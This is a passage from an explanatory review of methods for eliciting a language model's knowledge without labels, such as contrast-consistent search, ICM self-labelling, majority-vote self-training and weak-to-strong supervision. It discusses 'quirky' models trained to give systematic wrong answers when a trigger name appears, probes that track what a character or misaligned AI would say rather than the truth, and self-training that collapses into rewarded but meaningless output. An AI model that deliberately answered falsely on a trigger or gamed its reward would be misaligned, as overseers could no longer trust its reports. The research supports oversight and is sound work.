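| Positive | Negative | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Negative | Positive | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Negative | Negative | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both probes have zero loss on all four reviews. The truth probe classifies every review correctly, while the opinion probe gets two right. Reversing the opinion probe's sign would still leave it with two right, so using an answer key only to choose the sign wouldn't improve its accuracy.

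Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for probes with outputs between 0 and 1. Subtracting both outputs for a question from 1 reverses the probe's answer. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). They corrected the original formula so that the confidence term handles outputs near 1 the same way as outputs near 0. With that correction, the reversal doesn't change the loss, so someone could take an accurate probe and reverse its answers to any set of questions without affecting the loss.

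The proof shows that these probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can learn a feature only if the model's activations represent it along some direction, and most arbitrary rules for sorting questions have no such direction. Still, the proof means that a low loss is not enough to conclude that a probe has found truth. Experiments are needed to determine whether low-loss probes usually do.

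#### Inserted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews and added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others, at random. They trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the words were added. The principal-component probe had mostly learned to detect which word was at the end, and so had many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. A probe trained on labels still did well, so the activations still contained the information needed to classify the reviews.

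In a more realistic test, each prompt included Alice's opinion of the review, chosen at random. The probes predicted that opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The prompt also included a statement that everyone copies Alice's answers and ended with "I think it is", so a model might well predict her opinion next. This makes the result less surprising, but arguably more relevant to an overseer, who wants to separate what is true from what somebody in the text would say. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may instead detect only whether the last word matches the one in Alice's opinion.

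They also tried a prompt that didn't state Alice's opinion of each text. Its examples showed her sorting texts by topic but mislabeling those about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they were mostly right on other topics. Someone who tested such a probe only on other topics would have missed the problem.

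Even ordinary changes to the prompt's wording affected how well the probes worked. On questions about common misconceptions, they did better when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. An overseer without an answer key would have no obvious way to know which prompt to use.

### Removing distracting features

An inserted word such as "Banana" can mislead CCS even though it appears in both halves of a pair and should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this happens because a model also represents combinations of features. Suppose the activations for "positive" and "negative" differ along some direction by 6 in prompts with "Banana" and by 2 in prompts with "Shed". CCS subtracts averages over the whole dataset, which removes the average difference of 4. The remaining difference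 is +2 for "Banana" and −2 for "Shed", so the two words now look like opposite answers.

Their remedy, cluster normalisation, divides the prompts into groups and subtracts each group's average activation. In this example, it would remove the 6 from the "Banana" prompts and the 2 from the "Shed" prompts, leaving nothing for the probe to find along that direction. An algorithm forms the groups by putting similar activations together, so nobody has to know about the words in advance. It compares the average activation of each contrast pair. One half of every pair is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out in the average and not affect the grouping.

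They tested the method on Mistral 7B:

| Accuracy | Inserted words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| First principal component | 51% | 68% |
| First principal component with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Probe trained on labels | 94% | 85% |

This is a large improvement for CCS. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's stated opinion misled probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the result about companies on any of three models. How severe the problem is therefore depends on the model, but both groups found some form of it.

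Cluster normalisation didn't reduce the effect of wording. On a set of true and false claims, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, it was right 65% and 76% of the time. Laurito and colleagues say their method can't separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge it attributes to a character. The two halves of a contrast pair can differ in whether the character would believe them, just as they differ in truth, so subtracting averages doesn't remove that difference.

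### Models trained to err for Bob

Mallen and colleagues trained models whose outputs sometimes differ from the truth in a known way. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve types of question. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. For addition problems, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, so the model learned to treat "12 + 34 = 56" as true when the prompt contains Bob and false when it contains Alice.

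The main test imitates an overseer who can check only easy answers from a trustworthy model. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. They reported the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is an average AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct answers in prompts with Alice. A PGR of 0 means a probe is no better than one that learned Bob's mistakes.

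| Probe | PGR after training on Alice's easy questions | PGR after training on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75% | Not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| First principal component | 54% | 36% |

The last column shows that unsupervised probes did much worse when their training data included the hard questions, even though the researchers used the correct answers to set the sign. This weakens the main argument for these probes, which is that they can train on hard questions that nobody can mark. One possible reason for the drop is that the full set also mixes Alice's prompts with Bob's, which gives the probe another prominent difference to pick up.

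CCS and principal-component probes that did well on Alice's easy questions nearly always did well on Bob's hard ones too, and they rarely followed the model's output instead of the truth. Labelled probes were less predictable in this respect and needed a more careful choice of layer. An overseer could therefore use easy questions with known answers to judge whether to trust an unsupervised probe, at least if future models resemble these.

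But in Mistral 7B, the PGR of CCS fell from 67% to −1% when the researchers phrased the questions in many different ways, while that of the labelled probe on contrast pairs fell from 87% to 83%. When they ended every prompt with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", the PGR of CCS rose back to 52%.

### Could a few candidates be enough?

Burns had anticipated in 2022 that a model might represent several features that behave like truth. For example, a model that knows more than people do could represent both what a person would believe and what the model itself believes. Burns expected such features to be few. Researchers could find one, then search for another direction that has a low loss and is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had a complete list. If one of the features was the model's own belief, a little more information would be enough to identify it,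 since ten bits can distinguish among 1,024 candidates.

Burns also proposed a way to get that information without labels. On questions that no person can answer, the feature for human belief should be near 50%, while the feature for the model's belief should be far from 50%, so the confidence loss would favour the model's belief. This test would not be enough if the model also represented what a misaligned AI would say, because that feature could be far from 50% too. Burns sketched a separate test for this case, which assumes that the model's representation of such an AI would include when the AI is lying.

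Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be only a few candidates. A model can predict internet text better if it represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions. Any of these beliefs could satisfy the consistency loss, and so could those of a character introduced in the prompt.

The number of candidates may matter less than this disagreement suggests, since 20 bits are enough to tell a million apart. Getting those bits is the harder problem. Answers to ordinary questions can rule out astrologers and Alice, but, as with the two reporters in the vault example, they can't separate the model's beliefs from those of a well-informed person. Burns's test based on confidence avoids this difficulty only if people are uncertain about everything they don't know, and people are often confidently wrong. Burns's argument is therefore a reasonable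 plan for narrowing down the candidates, but it doesn't guarantee that the last one left is truth.

Schouten and Bloem have since made the listing step more practical. They look for directions along which the two halves of a pair cancel when added together, relative to how much the activations vary there. Their method has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights, and it gives a ranked list of directions instead of one. Each direction has a score for how strongly it separates the pairs. If one score stands out, the pairs probably differ in a single feature. If several are similar, CCS may be unreliable, and the researcher can find this out without labels.

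They used the list to investigate COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects on which CCS did little better than chance. In one question, a man cuts into a queue, and the two possible effects are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, and the second predicted the right answers with 70% accuracy.

Another variant adds more logical checks. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) trained CCS in 16 models on pairs of harmful and harmless statements, such as a stereotype and its negation. They then used a contradiction index to measure whether the probe gave both statements high probabilities or both low ones. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77. For 0.92 and 0.14, it is 0.20. A high index can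 reveal an incoherent probe, but a probe that consistently gave the stereotypes high probabilities and their negations low ones would also have a low index.

None of these variants has solved the problem of identifying truth. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues still found that most unsupervised probes picked up whichever feature was most prominent. CCS is now more useful for exploring which features a model represents than for answering questions whose answers nobody can check. Even in the COPA example, Schouten and Bloem needed the answer key to confirm that the second direction represented truth.

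## Training a model on labels it generates itself

Contrast-consistent search relies on consistency alone, and many features other than truth are consistent. Wen and colleagues also required each label to be easy to predict from the others, and they dropped the probe. In their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), a base model labels a set of examples. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt.

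### The score and the search

ICM gives a whole set of labelled examples D a single score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The first part, mutual predictability, is

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

To compute one term of the sum, the researchers put every other example and its label into the prompt, add example xᵢ, and record the log probability the model gives to label yᵢ. The sum is close to 0 if the model can predict each label from the others. The second part, I(D), counts contradictions using a simple rule that people supply, such as "two different answers to the same problem can't both be right". The weight α usually starts at 50.

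Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. Suppose the model, after seeing the other three labels, gives each label the probability in the second column:

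| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the first row fit the ordinary meaning of "harmless", and those in the second row fit the opposite meaning equally well. Contrast-consistent search couldn't tell these two rows apart, but here the words "harmless" and "True" are in the model's input, so it assigns the first row a higher probability. The third row fits no single concept and scores far worse.

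With these invented numbers, the useless fourth row gets the best score. Identical labels are very easy to predict, and the two contradictions lower the score by only 4 points, even though the formula counts each one twice. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so they added a repair step. For each contradictory pair, it tries every consistent combination of labels and picks the one with the highest score.

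The search works as follows:

1. Choose eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, which may already have a label, favouring examples that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable with the other labelled examples in the prompt, and repair any new contradictions.
4. Calculate the change in the score, Δ. If the score rose, keep the new label. If it fell, keep the label with probability exp(Δ/T).
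5. Lower T and go back to step 2.

T starts at 10 and is about 1.3 after a thousand steps. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9, and the label has no effect on how predictable the others are. With α = 50, adding the label changes the score by 50 × log 0.9 = −5.3. The search would keep it 59% of the time at the first step but less than 2% of the time at the thousandth. By then, a label usually has to make the others more predictable to be kept. A large α can therefore stall the search, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

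The search starts with eight randomly labeled examples because the model has too little context to understand the task if it starts with none, and the search often gets stuck if every example starts with a random label. Starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because the search can return to an example and correct its label.

### Matching correct labels, and beating people

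Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models to judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems were right, whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true, and which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless. The last task used Alpaca, a set of responses that crowd workers had compared.

| Source of the training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
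| People | 78.1% (answer key) | 92.0% (answer key) | 65.5% (crowd workers) |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |

For Alpaca, the "correct" answer is the majority view of four people, while each training label came from one person. The result therefore shows that ICM predicted the majority view better than training on individual raters' labels did, but not that ICM judged helpfulness correctly.

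Another task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people hired for the test were right 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Of these experiments, this one is closest to having an overseer who knows less than the model. The researchers could measure accuracy only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

The researchers also trained a chat assistant. The base version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning to get high scores. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on the human labels Anthropic uses in production. A separate production reward model scored the two assistants equally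 on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

The original search is too slow to use for the assistant and needs all the labelled examples to fit in one prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore divided the examples into groups, fine-tuned the model on all but one group, had it relabel the group left out, and repeated this for every group.

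ICM compared better with human labels on a weaker model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe an earlier run in which a preference model favoured the ICM-trained assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku over its human-supervised counterpart. On a benchmark for reward models, training with ICM slightly beat training on 5,000 human labels for Haiku but did worse for Sonnet. Most of the Sonnet gap came from two hard categories, where Sonnet reached 66% with the human labels and most other reward models were near chance. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to do better than human labels once models are broadly superhuman. That is plausible for tasks like guessing gender, where human accuracy is the limiting factor, but the Sonnet results show that good labels can still draw out abilities that ICM misses.

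The wording of the task is also a form of supervision. ICM could label responses for honesty because a person had asked for honesty and the model knew what the word meant. The method failed on the "sun" poems because the prompt asked only which poem was better, without stating the criterion.

### Cheaper methods on the same data

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success depends on mutual predictability. They tried three simpler methods on the same datasets, separately and in combination:

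- **Random examples.** They put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy within a percentage point of what correctly labelled examples gave. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four of them raised accuracy by about 10 and 13 points.
- **Enforced consistency.** They had the model label the training data without examples, corrected contradictions by trusting its most confident label, and fine-tuned it on the result. This nearly matched correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.
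- **Bootstrapping.** They used the model's own predictions as the labelled examples in its next prompt, usually for two rounds. On the gender task, one round was enough to match correct labels.

Random labels can help because they show the model the format and the kind of question, even though they contain no information about which answers are right. On GSM8K, however, accuracy with random labels stopped at about 61%, compared with 68% with correct labels. Bootstrapping was a way to close that gap.

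Part of the original contrast came from a weak baseline. The prompts Wen and colleagues used ended in a space. Llama models rarely encounter a space at the end of a text unless a number follows, so they tended to predict numbers instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space slightly improved accuracy without labels and improved accuracy with random examples more. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% accuracy from the base model with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original experiment, so much less of the improvement can be attributed to ICM.

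On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule also leaked information from the answer key. The data grouped the answers to each question so that those with the same truth value had to get the same label, and doing this required the answer key. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. If all the proposed cities in a group are wrong, the rule gives them the same label, so a model that recognises one wrong city also gets the others right.

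#### Larger datasets and failed reproductions

The near-tie with correct labels held only for small training sets. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. Training on all of them with correct labels gained about 10 points. The simpler methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size, so we don't know whether it would also fail to improve.

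They tried to reproduce ICM's original results, using the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. An overseer would need correct labels to know when accuracy had peaked and stop the search there. Without them, the overseer would see the search finish normally and have no reason to suspect that the final Alpaca labels were worse than guesses.

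Another reason to prefer the simpler methods is that they need less computation. Each step of ICM recalculates the predictability of every label so far, so labelling n examples takes at least n²/2 runs of the model, or about 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 500,000 for 1,000. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors. The computation needed for bootstrapping grows only in proportion to n, and bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

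These results don't show that the simpler methods would work where nobody knows the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues note that the datasets were balanced, had clear right answers and contained no false feature more prominent than truth. They say that closing most of the gap on such data "is not a very high bar".

### Rewarding the most common answer

ICM judges answers that already exist. Reinforcement learning can use self-generated labels while the model is producing its own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, sampled 64 answers to each problem and treated the most common one, y*, as correct. An answer y gets a reward r of 1 if it matches y* and 0 if it doesn't. The update to the model's weights θ, with step size η, is

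θ ← θ + η ∇ E[r(y, y*)]

which makes rewarded answers more likely. Then the model answers again, and the new majority becomes the label. Zuo and colleagues trained directly on the benchmark questions, without their answers, and measured accuracy on the same questions:

| Model | AIME 2024 (contest maths) | MATH-500 (contest maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
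| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

On another set of contest problems, the average accuracy of a single answer ended more than 20 points above that of the initial majority vote, even though that vote provided the first labels. On MATH-500, a smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest, where labels would be hardest to get.

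Zuo and colleagues attribute the success on hard problems to what they call a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. If the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them also differ from a wrong majority answer, so they correctly receive a reward of 0.

The 92% makes this explanation look stronger than it is. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 5, and the model gives ten answers: two are 7, one is 5, and the other seven are all different. The majority vote picks 7, so only the two 7s are rewarded. Seven of the ten rewards are still correct, because the seven other wrong answers get nothing. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.2, so the update makes 7 more likely and every other answer less likely, including 5. If the model gets better at such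 a problem, the improvement must come from what it learned on other problems.

Related methods reward confidence instead of agreement. One reward is the average log probability of the tokens in an answer. Others measure how far the model's predictions are from a uniform guess, or how low their entropy is. These methods need only one answer per problem and don't compare answers, so they can apply to open-ended text. Like majority voting, they rely on the model usually being right when it is confident.

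### Collapse

The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so a model can maximise it by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed almost exactly this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and rewarded it for matching its own majority answer. For the first few hundred steps, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did when the model was rewarded for matching the correct answers. Accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then fell sharply, while the reward rose sharply. By the end, the model was writing near-random text followed by a stock final answer that had almost nothing to do with the question.

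Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Early stopping worked well, but it required known answers for the 1% of problems (about 170) set aside to track accuracy. Taking all the majority labels from the original model, instead of updating them as the model changed, made training more stable without hurting accuracy. Training only on the third of problems with the largest majorities delayed the collapse. The last two remedies need no known answers, but an overseer using them still couldn't tell whether a collapse had begun.

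He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better engineering would solve the problem. They tuned four settings for each of five such rewards on a small Qwen model. Nearly every run improved and then got worse, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and one of the confidence rewards.

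### Improving a model or sharpening its answers

He and colleagues also provide the best evidence so far on what this training does to a model. They calculate the effect of one round of majority reward when a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its previous version. If the majority answer starts with probability p, training to the optimum would bring it to

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

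If β is 1 and a wrong answer starts with a probability of 40% and the right answer with 30%, three such rounds would raise the wrong answer to 93% and lower the right one to 3%. Actual training moves the probabilities in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round. The formula doesn't take correctness into account, so whichever answer is most probable at the start ends up with nearly all the probability, an effect that He and colleagues call sharpening.

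To test whether real training behaves this way, they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

A larger vote doesn't help if the leading answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The sampled majority may differ from the answer the model would favour over unlimited samples, or that favoured answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the chance of the first error with m samples is at most

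exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

where ρ is the probability that a single sample is right. If ρ is 0.6, the bound is 28% for 64 samples and 0.6% for 256. If ρ is 0.4, the same calculation means that a vote of 256 samples picks the wrong answer at least 99.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that such errors generally can't be identified without outside supervision, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report that on complex reasoning tasks the right answer is often in the minority.

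#### When accuracy still improves

Sharpening can raise accuracy considerably if the model's most common answer is usually right. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the rest among many wrong answers will be right close to 100% of the time after sharpening. This may account for much of the gain in TTRL, and it gives the user the benefit of a vote without having to draw 64 samples.

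Collapse also depends on the size of the training set. He et al. found that training on 512 or more problems consistently led to collapse, while training on 32 or 128 problems did not within 600 steps. They think a small set changes how the model handles those few problems without much affecting how it handles others. This would explain why TTRL was stable on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

Their strangest result came from training a model on 32 problems chosen so that almost all the majority answers were wrong. Its accuracy still improved on two other sets of contest problems. The labels can't have taught the model many correct answers, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps to give its most common answer more often, which helps whenever that answer is right. Better scores after self-training are therefore weak evidence that the labels were correct.

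He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of whether a model would benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning, and it predicted the benefit well for seven models. Measuring collapse by their definition requires an answer key, although they describe the test as label-free. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with those from the key.

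#### Attempts to keep the right answer alive

Once sharpening has removed the right answer from the samples, no later check can select it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to intervene before that happens, and gains about two points on average for one model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the labels from rephrased versions of the question or from a separate copy of the model, which makes the model less likely to drift towards a stock answer.

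Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, combined majority rewards with a bonus for rare answers. On MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and increased the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 samples, but a single answer was right less often than with majority rewards alone. They also proved that a bonus which treats all answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged, so it can't move a right answer from second place to first, though it can keep that answer from disappearing.

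When the correct answer isn't the most common one, selecting it takes information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined majority voting with checks by a software tool and raised one model's average on three maths benchmarks from 45.9% to 48.8%, with the largest relative gains on the hardest problems. He et al. had models check their own answers to puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, which is hard to find but easy to check. Accuracy rose well above what a confidence reward achieved, and training didn't collapse. As with proofs in Lean, this method helps only where answers are easy to check.

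### Random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to their answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

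A random reward favours no answer on average, so the improvement must come from the model, the training algorithm or the test. The review describes three competing explanations:

- The algorithm limits the size of each update, a step called clipping, and this may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.
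- Stronger models may benefit more in general, since some models outside the Qwen family also gain and the effect of clipping looks too small.

Memorisation seems to explain much of the gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation in the Qwen models it tested but not in Llama or OLMo. On a benchmark without this problem, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Formatting also contributes. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the official chat format sharply lowers the accuracy of the Qwen base models, and much of the apparent gain from training restores the accuracy they have without that format.

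But neither explanation is complete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo model, from different stages of its development, on the same answers with the same random rewards. One improved more than the other, so the outcome depends on the model being trained as well as on which answers happen to be rewarded. Prompts made entirely of random tokens produced little improvement, which suggests training draws on something the model associates with the task.

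TTRL's largest gain on AIME 2024 and one of its largest on MATH-500 came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improves when trained with random rewards. The 15-point gain of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 is better evidence that majority labels help. To show that self-generated labels caused an improvement, researchers should train the same model with random rewards as a control, and test on problems published after the model's release.

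### "Verifier-free" methods with an answer key

Some methods with similar names still use correct answers. A verifier, the program that compares a model's answer with the reference answer, works for numbers but may reject "the Versailles treaty" when the reference is "the Treaty of Versailles". *RLPR* (2025), which has "without verifiers" in its full title, removes this program but keeps the reference answer. It substitutes the reference for the model's final answer and uses as the reward the probability that the model gives to the reference after its own reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) instead measures how likely the model is to produce the reference answer after producing its own.

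*DARL* (2026) describes rewards of this kind as working "without external supervision", although its formula contains the reference answer. These methods extend reinforcement learning to subjects where correct answers can take many forms, but someone still has to write a correct answer for every training question.

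## Training on easy examples or on a weaker supervisor's labels

An overseer who can't answer every training question correctly may still provide some useful labels. For example, a physics teacher can mark school exercises reliably and can guess whether a proposed solution to a research problem is right, perhaps with 70% accuracy. Training a model on the correctly marked exercises in the hope that it also improves at research problems relies on easy-to-hard generalization. Training a model more capable than the teacher on the teacher's error-prone guesses is weak-to-strong supervision. Researchers call the source of the labels the supervisor and the model that learns from them the student.

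### How a student can exceed its supervisor

Suppose a supervisor labels statements as true or false and gets a random 30% wrong. The student model trained on these labels already represents which statements are true, and 70% of the true ones are labelled "true". It can't predict which labels are wrong, so it minimises its training loss by giving "true" a probability of 70% for every true statement. The answer it gives the higher probability is then always correct.

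If the supervisor instead gets exactly the longest 30% of statements wrong, the student can reach zero loss by reversing its answer whenever a statement is long. It is then as accurate as the supervisor, and more data of the same kind would not help.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's language models to compare how different kinds of label errors affect students. They started with correct labels and introduced the same number of errors in different ways. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they soon learned to reproduce errors placed on the longest examples. In an extreme test, the researchers ended every question with the supervisor's verdict, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" This made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy, and the average student did almost no better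 than its supervisor.

When the supervisor was a real, smaller model, larger students copied fewer of its errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. A very capable model would probably represent human behaviour well enough to predict people's mistakes, which is the "human simulator" problem from the vault example.

The argument also assumes that the student already represents the concept. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo models saved during pre-training. Early versions failed to outperform their supervisors, but later ones succeeded after a fairly distinct transition. Success also correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its activations.

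### Correct labels for easier questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well easy examples can replace hard ones. They recorded a model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and without any, and calculated

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model answers 50% of college questions correctly without examples, 60% with college-level examples and 58% with school-level ones, the school-level examples give 80% of the improvement that the college-level ones give. For Llama 2 70B, this share was usually between 70% and 100% on science questions, trivia and mathematics word problems, and ten examples in the prompt could be enough to reach it. The share fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. In one test on college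 science and mathematics questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

Hase and colleagues think the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. Some of the benefit could come from showing the model the format, as it did in the experiments with randomly labelled examples. They tested this with trivially simple questions in the right format and found that accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were. However, people had answered all of the "hard" questions, and Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of them before.

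Results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles, with difficulty rated from players' results. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, well above the ratings in the easiest training sets. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as without the training, or slightly worse. An overseer who could check only puzzles rated up to 1500 would have seen steady improvement, with no sign that it stopped on harder puzzles.

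#### Training a judge on easy problems

Labels for easy problems can also train a model to evaluate answers. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained an evaluator on the first three levels to predict whether each step of a solution was correct, then used it to score solutions to problems from the two hardest levels.

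One use for the scores is weighted voting, which adds up the scores for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If a model answers 7 twice, with scores of 0.2 and 0.3, and 5 once, with a score of 0.9, an ordinary vote picks 7 but a weighted vote picks 5. A correct answer can therefore win even when the model gives a wrong answer more often. Weighted voting consistently beat ordinary voting, and by more on harder problems.

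Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy over all levels rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model that had trained on every level. But most of this gain came from easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, while on hard problems it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%. They also used validation problems from all five levels to choose the best version of each model, so answers to hard problems had some influence on the result.

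### Error-prone labels for the target task

Experiments on weak-to-strong supervision usually put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the standard procedure:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels to make the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels to make the student.
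3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered has the same form as for the "quirky" models, with the supervisor's accuracy as the floor:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In an image-classification experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the ceiling, which is the same model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, was 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.42. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

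Researchers need correct labels to measure all three accuracies and to train the ceiling model. They can use PGR to compare methods on tasks with answer keys, but an overseer can't calculate it in the target domain. PGR also doesn't account for how well the student would have done without any training, so a student that was already far better than its supervisor can have a high PGR even if the weak labels added little.

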